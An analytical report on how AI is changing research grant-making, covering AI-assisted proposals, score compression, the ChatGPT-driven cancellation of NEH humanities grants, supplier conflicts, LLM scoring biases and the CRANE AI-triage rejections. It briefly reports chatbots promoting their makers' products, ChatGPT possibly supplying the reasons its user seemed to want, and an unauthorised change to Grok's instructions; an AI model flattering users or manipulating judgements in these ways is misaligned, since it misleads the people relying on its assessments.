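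The lack of extra highly cited papers is weaker evidence that AI-assisted projects are unambitious. The awards began in 2023 or 2024, and the team counted citations only up to November 2025. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers tend to do badly in citation counts over such short periods, so any breakthroughs could still be missing from the results.

Qian and colleagues' measure can't fully establish that ideas are already becoming more alike, although they describe their result as evidence of this. The measure ranks abstracts within each year, so the average rank is always about 50, and the ranks would stay the same if every proposal moved closer to past awards by the same amount. The study shows that AI-heavy proposals are more conventional than others from the same year, but it doesn't measure how much either agency's whole portfolio has narrowed.

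Some of the difference may also come from the writing rather than the research. An LLM could replace unusual phrases with standard ones without changing the experiments. Comparing the rewritten 2021 abstracts with the originals would test this, since both describe the same science. If the rewrites were closer to past awards, wording would explain at least part of the result. The study is also likely to miss researchers who get an idea from a chatbot but write the abstract themselves, because they leave little trace.

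As far as the team knows, human reviewers chose all these awards. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the researchers can only speculate about the reason for the NIH result. NIH reviewers may reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and AI may help applicants write proposals of that kind. If so, applicants' use of AI can make a funder's portfolio more conventional even if the funder uses no AI. A funder that also trained a model on its past awards could strengthen this tendency.

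Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that NIH does not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, though it allows limited help. NSF encourages but does not require applicants to say how they used AI. NIH's rule is hard to apply to individuals because the detection method used by Qian and colleagues estimates how much AI-like text an abstract contains and can't prove who wrote it.

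### Scores bunched near the top

AI assistance could also make it harder for reviewers to tell proposals apart. The clearest signs come from the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where the share of proposals below the quality threshold has fallen to about 5%. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, link this fall to AI-assisted writing, which they argue has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance.

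Kamerlin (2026), in *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship*, reports that most panels in the 2025 round required a score of 96 or 97 out of 100 for funding. In 13 of the 16 panels, at least a fifth of proposals scored 93 or more. A researcher in Kamerlin's group scored 96.4 and did not even make the reserve list.

Only half the marks in these scores are for "excellence", which covers matters such as supervision and training as well as research quality. Kamerlin gave Google's Gemini 3 a short description of an imaginary applicant and asked it to explain what the applicant and the host laboratory would learn from each other. It produced a convincing draft with specific techniques and training plans. This one example shows why such sections may no longer distinguish between applicants, but it can't show how much AI raised the scores.

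Applicants' use of AI is not the only possible explanation for the rise in applications and scores. Applications rose by 64% in one year, and Science|Business' *"Coin toss" competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that the European Commission attributes this to more applicants from outside the EU. That could explain the number of applications, but it would explain the higher scores only if the new applicants were unusually strong. Reviewers may also have become more generous, perhaps because some of them used AI.

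Munger writes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the distribution of scores was very stable from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025, when ChatGPT had already been available for two years. Better models and wider use could have caused the sudden jump, but so could a change in how reviewers marked that round. The Commission could test this by asking reviewers to score a mixture of old and new proposals without telling them the year of each.

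Score compression makes the outcome depend more on luck, whatever caused the compression. Suppose that real differences between proposals and reviewers' random errors contribute equally to the variation in scores. Two independent panels' scores would then correlate at 0.5. If each panel funded its top 10%, about 32% of one panel's winners would also win at the other. If AI assistance halved the spread of the visible differences and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.2 and the overlap to 17%, compared with 10% if both panels chose winners by lottery.

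### Judging people instead of proposals

Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon expect these problems to get worse as AI agents take over more of the writing. They think the worst proposals improve while the best stay the same, which makes the two harder to tell apart. They also worry about agents helping to review proposals as well as write them. Rees told Times Higher Education that if all the agents have learned from the same past work, the system will "just measure how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded".

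The argument depends on what reviewers learn from a well-written proposal. Suppose 20% of applicants have an excellent idea. Without AI, 90% of them write a polished proposal, compared with 30% of everyone else. A polished proposal then has a 43% chance of containing an excellent idea. If an AI agent can polish every proposal with almost no effort, that chance falls to 20%, and reviewers can no longer use polish to identify excellent ideas.

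Reviewers can still judge whether an experiment would answer its question, however polished the proposal is. Selection might even become fairer if polish stopped being a signal, since judging proposals by it puts people who write in a second language at a disadvantage. Rees and Wilsdon's argument is strongest if AI agents can also supply convincing ideas and methods. But some AI-written proposals would then describe research worth funding, and the funder would mainly need to assess whether the applicants could carry it out.

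Rees and Wilsdon propose that funders pay less attention to written proposals and more to the lead scientist, the team, and their past and current research, Times Higher Education reports. AI would build a profile of each candidate from their publication impact, collaborations, range of methods and career path. RoRI adds that funders could also use AI to look for signs of novelty and potential impact. Rees and Wilsdon reject a ban on AI-written applications because funders could not enforce it, and Rees says that attempts to detect AI produce many false positives.

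Judging people more than proposals could encourage bolder research, because scientists would have less reason to cut risky experiments from their proposals. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports people in this way, and its results are consistent with this idea, though its terms were also more generous.

Automated selection risks giving money to people who already have it. Human review has already distributed funding very unevenly. In 2018, *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reported that 10% of NIH-funded investigators received 40% of the research project money, and the top 1% received 11%.

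Some of this advantage comes from earlier luck. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants just above the funding line later collected more than twice as much money as those just below it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped applying. In British medical research, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that an early grant led to more research income later. Across the whole sample it made no other difference to academic results, though women who won grants gained more citations and influence than women who did not. A profile that used past grants as a sign of ability would therefore count some of this luck as merit.

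However, an early funding setback does not always last. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. Those who missed received $0.29 million less from NIH on average over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the following five, and their later work outperformed the winners'. A system that gave too much weight to early grants would have favoured the group whose later work was weaker.

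Funders could reduce the problem by taking past funding into account. In the study of investigators at one leading US institution, doubling a scientist's funding was associated with about 26% more papers. If two scientists were equally able but one had twice the funding, a profile that counted papers would therefore rank that one higher. Dividing papers by dollars would overcorrect, because the better-funded scientist would have only about 63% as many papers per dollar as the other. A fairer profile would compare each scientist's output with that of others with similar funding.

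That adjustment would not remove every bias. In the Canadian competitions that Witteman and colleagues compared, women did relatively worse when reviewers focused on the scientist rather than the science. An AI profile might avoid some of the reviewers' prejudices, but its data would still reflect earlier ones. Rees and Wilsdon recognise the risk to early-career researchers, under-represented groups and less prestigious institutions, and call for transparency and care in designing the systems.

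Applicants can game track records too. Some of the New Zealand scientists interviewed by O'Kane and colleagues put a senior colleague's name first on an application even when a junior researcher had led the work. The senior scientist then got credit for the grant, which made the next one easier to win. AI may also help people build a record. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use it publish far more papers. Past publications may therefore become a less reliable guide to ability, just as polished proposals have.

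Rees suggests judging track records by career stage, but someone who has just finished a doctorate may have only a few papers, often written with a supervisor. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships are for such early-career researchers, so Rees's suggestion would be hardest to apply in the competition with the clearest evidence of score compression.

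## How control of the criteria becomes control of the agenda

When scientists write proposals to suit a funder's criteria, whoever sets those criteria also influences work that the funder never sees. Usually the funder sets them as part of its job. A government agency that moves money from cancer to infectious disease changes the research agenda, but it has a mandate to do so. Agenda capture happens when someone without a recognised mandate gains control over which questions get studied.

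Capture is deliberate if someone without authority over the grants writes criteria to favour or exclude a subject. It is commercial if the interests of a company that supplies a selection tool influence which proposals the tool rates highly. It can also be unintended, because a model may rate some kinds of proposal more highly than others, or an update may change its ratings, and awards then shift without anyone choosing it.

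A US court has documented one case of deliberate capture in detail. The evidence on commercial capture comes from other industries, and the evidence on unintended capture comes mostly from experiments with LLMs. This evidence doesn't establish whether either kind has happened in grant-making.

### How officials chose which humanities grants to cancel

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). The agency funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the president's executive office, carried out the cancellations. Scholarly associations and grantees sued. The evidence they obtained appears in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling of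 7 May 2026 by Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York.

At NEH, experts normally assess the proposals, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the agency's chair decides. Grant cancellations were very rare. One senior official with about two decades at the agency could remember only a couple, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

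In January 2025 the president ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable, but did not cancel any at this stage.

Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had experience running grant programmes or judging humanities work. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of words labelled "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship" and "gay". He sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants". The list had no equivalent terms for majority groups, such as "white" or "heterosexual", according to *American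 Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

The agency sent Fox and Cavanaugh its staff ratings the next day, and they added grants they chose themselves to the list. They worked from a spreadsheet, using a short description of each project, the size of the grant and how much of it was unspent. Cavanaugh testified that they did not read the applications or look at the projects' websites.

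Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". Fox submitted each grant's description with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin its answer with yes or no and explain it in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Some of the answers made little sense. One grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT classified it as DEI, but its explanation mentioned only the industry's influence on local officials and the effect on waste and infrastructure rules. Another grant was for a complete scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

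The answers were also inconsistent. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but "no" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war. The reason it gave for the "no" was that the programme "focuses on veterans", which was equally true of the discussion series.

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the final lists alongside the staff ratings, so each grant had a yes or no and a short "DEI Rationale". The lists went to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. He later testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

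McDonald objected to some of the results. On 1 April he told Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale showed no DEI component, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox then sent the cancellation notices from an account outside the agency, with McDonald's typed signature. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

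### What the court decided

McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, because Congress gave the power to make awards to NEH's chair, acting with the council's advice, and gave DOGE none. The president's orders could not give DOGE that authority, and they described its role as advisory anyway. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon found that the emails and his other answers contradicted him. On these findings, the case is one of capture in the strict sense, because people with no mandate to choose among humanities projects did so.

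The cancellations also violated the constitutional right to free speech. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may decline to pay for an activity. But NEH pays scholars to express their own ideas, and McMahon held that officials could not withdraw grants because they disliked the viewpoint they saw in a project or because the previous administration had made the awards. It did not matter whether ChatGPT had labelled a project correctly, since the officials had acted on the label.

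Congress had told NEH to support work on the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, so DOGE's grounds for cancellation included subjects that the law encouraged. McMahon accepted that a new administration can set different priorities for future awards, as long as it stays within the law.

On equal protection, McMahon found that the search terms and hundreds of ChatGPT's explanations had singled out projects because they concerned a particular race, religion, sex or other protected trait. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that the film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". The government needed a very strong justification for sorting grants this way, and McMahon thought it had made no serious attempt to give one.

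Government lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into the lists. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that once officials adopt an AI system's classifications, those classifications are the government's own.

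The ruling requires the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and bars it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. It does not order the government to pay the grantees immediately. A claim for the money may have to go to a different court.

The day after the decision, it was unclear whether the government would appeal (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). The Constitutional Accountability Center says the federal appeals court for New York is now considering the equal protection question. The court was due to hear the scholarly associations' separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

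CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to hear another dispute, over the cancellation of research grants at the University of California. Declining a case does not settle its legal questions.

### What ChatGPT added

The officials wanted large cuts before ChatGPT was involved. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million unspent, which could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". McMahon counts 1,057 cancelled grants that carried a DEI label. If about 1,477 grants were cancelled in all, some 400 of them did not have that label.

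ChatGPT saved less time than it might seem. It answered the question for about 1,160 descriptions. At two minutes each, one person could have read them all in about 39 hours, and Fox and Cavanaugh had three weeks. Reading the applications themselves, at an hour each, would have taken one person 29 working weeks. The officials saved far more time by deciding not to read the applications, a choice they could have made without AI.

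ChatGPT probably had more effect on how many kinds of project could be cut as DEI. A search for words like "tribal" or "gay" would probably not find a history of plastics or an edition of Roman laws, but almost anything in the humanities could be said to relate "at all" to DEI if the term is left undefined. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred that its user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is plausible, because LLMs often tell users what they seem to want to hear, but nobody tested it in this case, and the wording of the question might be enough to explain the results. Running the same descriptions again with a clear definition of DEI would help to separate the two explanations.

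ChatGPT also gave a one-sentence reason for each decision, which made the lists look as if someone had considered the projects one by one. These reasons left much more evidence than an official crossing out titles would have, and they later counted against the government because they recorded that projects had been marked down for concerning Black or Jewish people or women.

The plaintiffs had to go to court to find out about ChatGPT's role. The government first handed over 27 documents, which it called the complete record. None of them mentioned AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes months of disputes over these documents.

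AI's effect on the portfolio may therefore have been fairly small, since the same officials would probably have cancelled most of the grants without it. The damage came from the officials' unchecked control over the criteria. The NEH staff who first rated the grants used the same political categories, but no grants were cancelled on the basis of their ratings alone.

Whether the agenda changes also depends on where the money goes next. The cancellation notices said that NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction". The plaintiffs contended that the administration wanted the money for a planned sculpture park, the National Garden of American Heroes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

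A text scan affects research just as much when the people who control it have legal authority over the funding. NIH's scan also targets unwanted subjects, but the agency's own staff and director make the decisions. If a scan like that removed a subject, the scientists who studied it would lose as much as the humanities scholars did. It would be harder for them to argue that someone had captured the agenda, and they would have more reason to complain to the people who appoint the director.

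### Suppliers with interests of their own

A company that supplies a selection tool might benefit from some of the decisions the tool influences. Medicine provides an example. Practice Fusion, an American company, supplied doctors with patient-record software that displayed treatment alerts, which looked like neutral medical advice. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the US Department of Justice, it had sought nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert designed to increase prescriptions of that maker's type of drug.

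The supplier can also be a competitor. In the early 1980s, many American travel agents booked flights through Sabre, a computer system owned by American Airlines. The airline gave its own flights favourable positions on the screen. Agents tended to book from the top of the list, so the order affected sales even though every flight was available. US regulators restricted the practice in 1984. Busy funding staff could similarly favour proposals at the top of a ranked list.

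Some evidence suggests that LLMs can favour their makers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots from five companies for manipulative behaviour and found that some tended to promote their developer's own products. It concluded that some companies had designed their models to do this. The test is better evidence of the behaviour than of the intention, since a model might also favour a product because it appears often in the training data.

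A chatbot recommending its maker's product is very different from a model marking down a rival's research, but AI companies now have interests in many subjects that a public funder might support. A proposal could examine the safety of a company's models, develop a cheaper alternative to them or measure the harm they do to workers. If a funder used that company's model to score such proposals, it would be using a tool made by an interested party. A human reviewer with a similar interest would normally have to declare it and step aside.

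The same companies are becoming research funders, through bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. If a company's model also scored proposals for public agencies, the company's preferences could affect two sources of money that applicants think of as separate. This would add to the influence that large donors already have on small fields. No one would need to be dishonest, because the company's staff might sincerely hold the views about good research that they trained into the model.

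Companies seem unlikely to bias scores deliberately. Grant review is a tiny part of their business, and a scandal could harm them far more than the bias helped them. They also train general models for millions of users, so changing a model would be a clumsy way to affect one funder's awards. Influence through defaults seems more likely. For example, a supplier might provide standard criteria that reward commercial promise, and a busy funder might never change them.

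Data suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Elsevier publishes thousands of academic journals and owns Scopus, a database that funders can use to analyse research. An independent board limits this conflict by advising on which journals Scopus includes. But a forecasting tool built on any such database would still reflect its owner's decisions about what to collect.

Running a model on the funder's own computers solves part of the problem. The companies that made the models in the UKRI test, for example, could not read the proposals or change the models between rounds. But any preference the models had acquired in training would remain.

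### Preferences that nobody chose

Fox decided that projects related to DEI should lose their grants. The term was undefined, and ChatGPT, not anyone at DOGE, classified Roman law as DEI. Any funder that gives a model loosely worded criteria leaves part of the decision to the model, even if its intentions are good.

The best-known test of one such preference is *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). The researchers gave LLMs pairs of descriptions of consumer products, academic papers or films, one written by a person and one by an LLM, and asked the models to choose between the items. The models tended to choose the item described by an LLM.

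Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, to check whether the LLM descriptions were simply better. People preferred the LLM versions less strongly than the LLMs did, which suggests that quality does not explain the whole effect. However, the group of human judges was small, and choosing between two abstracts is much simpler than assessing a research plan. The result fits the studies of job applications, where LLMs also tended to favour AI-written text.

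In grant-making, a preference for AI-like prose could affect which subjects get funded as well as how proposals are written. AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF tended to be more conventional, so a model that gave extra points for AI-like prose might favour conventional research without directly rewarding it.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of prestige by having an LLM make about 27,000 evaluations of economics papers while varying the author's name and institution. The model could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but it also favoured well-known economists, prominent institutions and men. Because the researchers attached different names to the same papers, differences in quality cannot explain these preferences.

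Human reviewers can also favour famous authors. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 65% when only the junior researcher's name appeared. An LLM that favours famous authors could still be fairer than these reviewers, but the two are hard to compare because the experiments used different scales.

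A funder can avoid much of this bias by hiding names from the model, as "la Caixa" does. It could not hide them if it adopted Rees and Wilsdon's proposal to have AI build profiles of applicants, because a profile largely describes who the applicant is and where they have worked.

Preferences between topics are harder to measure than preferences between authors. A test can change the author's name without changing the science, but a different topic makes it a different proposal, and one topic may really be more promising than another. Researchers have more often tested LLMs' political opinions. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 conversational models 11 political questionnaires, and most of the answers were left of centre. LLMs might therefore favour social science on subjects that the left cares about, but the questionnaires didn't test this.

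However, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers to such questionnaires can change when they no longer have to pick from fixed options. In the humanities case, ChatGPT readily produced reasons that officials used to cancel projects on race and gender, so whatever political leaning it had did not protect those projects. The question a funder asks a model may therefore matter more than the political leaning of the model's other answers.

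Even a slight preference could matter in a close competition. Suppose a funder supports the top 10% of proposals, the scores follow a bell curve, and the model adds 0.2 standard deviations to the score of every proposal on one small topic. Those proposals' chance of an award rises from 10% to 14%, so the topic gets about 40% more grants even though the research is no better. In the UKRI call where the model's scores were bunched closely together, a bonus of this size would be less than 0.06 points, too small for anyone to notice by reading individual scores.

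Preferences can also change without the funder doing anything. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether numbers were prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. The same question can therefore get different answers three months apart from a service with the same name. Identifying primes has little to do with judging proposals, though, and later models are far more capable.

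A supplier may not know about a change either. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so strange. If a similar change took a tenth of a point off the scores of proposals on one subject, applicants would see only a few more rejections, and the funder's written criteria would not change.

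## Who answers for an automated funding decision

Applicants can challenge a faulty or biased model only if they know that a funder used it, how it affected their proposal and who was responsible. A British funding call in 2026 left all of this unclear.

### The CRANE call

CRANE is a network of cybersecurity researchers led from the University of Oxford and funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for pilot projects lasting up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to distribute, with a limit of £50,000 per award. One suggested topic was how people who work with AI can avoid automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice.

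CRANE (2026) told applicants in the call document that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would identify proposals that were not fundable and make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have concluded that AI might help the reviewers but that people would decide which proposals to reject.

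An AI tool rejected half of the proposals in a UKRI-funded call before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics were dismayed and directed some of their criticism at UKRI. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the review and look again at every application.

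The dispute also raised questions about confidentiality. A Research Professional News headline, listed on the University of Sheffield project page, reads "Funder defends data security after 'AI-based triage' row". CRANE had promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers. It could have kept that promise by running a model on its own computers. If it sent the text to an outside company, even under a strict contract, it shared proposals with a recipient that its privacy notice didn't list. Confidentiality matters more than usual in cybersecurity, where a proposal may describe weaknesses in real systems.

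In the same month, UKRI announced that its own work on AI assessment would start with a trial on past applications, where a mistake can't lose anyone a grant. A network spending UKRI's money had therefore gone much further than UKRI itself planned to. The announcement set no rule for such networks. UKRI is also under political pressure to put less effort into assessment. Salmon reports that the science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

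Rejecting half the proposals is a severe cut for any tool with the accuracy found in published tests. A tool that matched the best model tested by Thelwall and colleagues would have a rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, dropping the bottom half would remove about 32% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top tenth. That share would be about 10% with a correlation of 0.6, as in the neutron-beam study, and 50% with a random cut. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than either of these models.

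The cut probably saved little work. The longest proposals could be 4,000 words, so at 200 words a minute one person could read 50 of them in about 17 hours. Writing reviews takes longer, but a quick human check of the rejected half would have been practical. The projects were due to start between October and December and finish by June 2027, so redoing the review also tightened the schedule for applicants the AI had passed.

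Comparing the two reviews would show whether the AI had removed proposals that people wanted to fund. The comparison would be fair only if the second group of reviewers did not know which proposals the AI had rejected.

### What applicants need in order to object

CRANE gave applicants some notice by writing in the full call document that it "may" use AI to assess proposals. Applicants could not tell from this whether it would, and the document did not name a tool, a supplier or a cut-off score. The web page for the call, CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, gave the topics, money and dates but did not mention the possible use of AI. However, anyone preparing a serious proposal would have needed the full document.

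Funders have a practical reason to be this vague, because they can't predict how many people will apply. Salmon notes that in another recent UKRI call, the funder told applicants only that it might limit numbers if it received more applications than it could assess. But CRANE could still have explained what an AI would do if it used one. ARPA-H did this when it announced the LLM summaries in its IGoR programme. Granted, a company that sells software to grant applicants, says in its blog post *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* that no US agency had officially disclosed this kind of use before.

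In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, UKRI also promises to make its expectations clear to applicants and organisations. It reserves the right to reject applications, bar people from applying and end funding when it upholds an allegation of misconduct involving generative AI. Those penalties would be hard to apply to a case like CRANE's, because a network that had openly reserved the right to use AI would probably not be guilty of misconduct, even if it used the tool badly.

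Rejected applicants need to know why they were turned down. An LLM can write a plausible defence of almost any decision, as ChatGPT did for the humanities grants, but its explanation may not reflect what produced the score. An ERC rule for human reviewers deals with a similar problem. Reviewers may use a secure AI tool to expand their bullet points into paragraphs, provided that it adds no new judgements, so a person has formed the judgement before the AI writes anything. The ERC would still rather receive the bullet points, because the content matters more than the presentation.

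CRANE's call document described no way to appeal or ask for feedback. Appeals against human review are also limited. NIH, for example, lets applicants appeal if they can point to bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise or a factual error that could have changed the result, but not because they disagree with the reviewers' scientific opinion. These grounds are harder to use against a model. An applicant can look up a reviewer's publications to judge their expertise, but would need test results to show that a model is poor at assessing, say, research on secure robots.

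An appeal also depends on what the funder recorded. CRANE said it would keep a record of the decision-making process until March 2030, without specifying what the record would contain. To reconstruct an AI rejection, someone would need the following:

- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the full prompt, including the criteria
- the text the model received, since some systems read only part of a proposal
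- every score and comment it produced, including repeated runs
- the cut-off, and the name of whoever chose it

A complete prompt may be of little use without the model's version number, because a supplier can update or withdraw a model. Repeated runs matter because LLM scores vary between runs. If a proposal falls just below the cut-off on one run and above it on the next, chance decided the result, and only a record of both runs would show this.

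Several organisations shared responsibility for the CRANE decision. UKRI supplied the money through EPSRC, the network designed the process, and someone else may have built the model. The call document made reviewers "accountable within CRANE for their reviews", but no reviewer was accountable for a proposal that none had read. The award panel could not answer for the rejection of a proposal that never reached it. The managers chose the tool and its cut-off, but the document did not mention their responsibility for individual rejections.

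### When a person approves the machine's list

A funder could try to fix this by having an official approve the list of rejections. An official with four hours to check 300 proposals would have 48 seconds for each, enough to read the title and the model's comment but not the research plan. The official would be formally responsible for all 300 decisions but would have made very few of them.

People who have more time may still defer to software instead of judging independently. In a 2012 review of studies, mostly from health care, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt found that people who received wrong advice from decision-support software were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without the software. In some studies, clinicians changed correct answers to match the software's wrong advice.

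Experience only partly protects people against wrong automated advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
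| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A grant reviewer might defer to a machine even more than a radiologist does, because a radiologist can eventually learn whether a patient had cancer, while nobody learns what a rejected project would have found. But scientists tend to have strong opinions about research in their own field and may be willing to disagree with the machine.

The most relevant experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. Wagh and Hanna's *The future of grant making* describes the experiment as a collaboration with Harvard Business School and two other universities. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, who reported the results in 2024, had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 global health proposals. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

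Screeners who had help from the AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it included an explanation. Experts and non-experts behaved similarly. The AI may have been right, so following its advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. But funders that use these explanations to give applicants better reasons could also make the people checking the AI less likely to overrule it.

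People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect in a US county, where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about each family and the authority to depart from the score.

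Readers at "la Caixa" overruled more than a third of the algorithms' flags in 2025, according to Briefly. If they had approved every flag, the approvals alone wouldn't show whether they had read carefully or not at all. A high rate of reversals is better evidence that people are deciding, though it doesn't show that they reverse the right decisions.

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article and argues that such policies can make matters worse. People are often unable to do the checking these policies require, yet their presence makes a flawed tool seem acceptable and lets its designers shift blame to the people overseeing it.

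### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make such a decision only with the person's explicit consent, where a specific law allows it, or where a contract with the person makes it necessary. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

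A funder cannot avoid these rules by adding a person who approves everything. Under official European guidance, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that calculates credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on its score. By the same reasoning, a supplier that scores applicants for a funder might have duties of its own, even though the funder issues the rejections.

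In another credit case, decided in February 2025, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most decisions that significantly affect people by machine alone, provided they tell those people about the decision, let them comment on it, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, which an applicant might give to explain a career break. The Act treats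 a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

On the reported facts, the CRANE rejections look solely automated, because no human had seen the proposals. It is less clear whether they were significant enough for the law to apply. A university's loss of a £50,000 pilot grant is not in itself an effect on a person, and the loss may have little effect on a professor with other funding. But CRANE let early-career researchers request funding for their own salaries, and a rejected applicant could lose their job. A court might also consider how far the tool was judging the researchers rather than their ideas. CRANE required details of the researchers' track records, which would strengthen the argument that the tool was processing personal data to evaluate them.

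Courts do not appear to have applied these rules to research grants. If the rules do apply, the split between funder, network and supplier matters less than it seems, because the organisation that decides why and how to use the data remains responsible even when another company runs the software. For CRANE, that organisation would probably be its host university.

Britain has no general legal duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, and a leading case concerns research money. In 1993 the Institute of Dental Surgery challenged the Higher Education Funding Council over a low research rating that had reduced its funding. The court held that the council did not have to explain the rating, because the rating was a matter of expert academic judgement. A funder that let an AI tool reject a proposal that nobody had read would find it harder to use that argument, because no academic would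 have judged the proposal.
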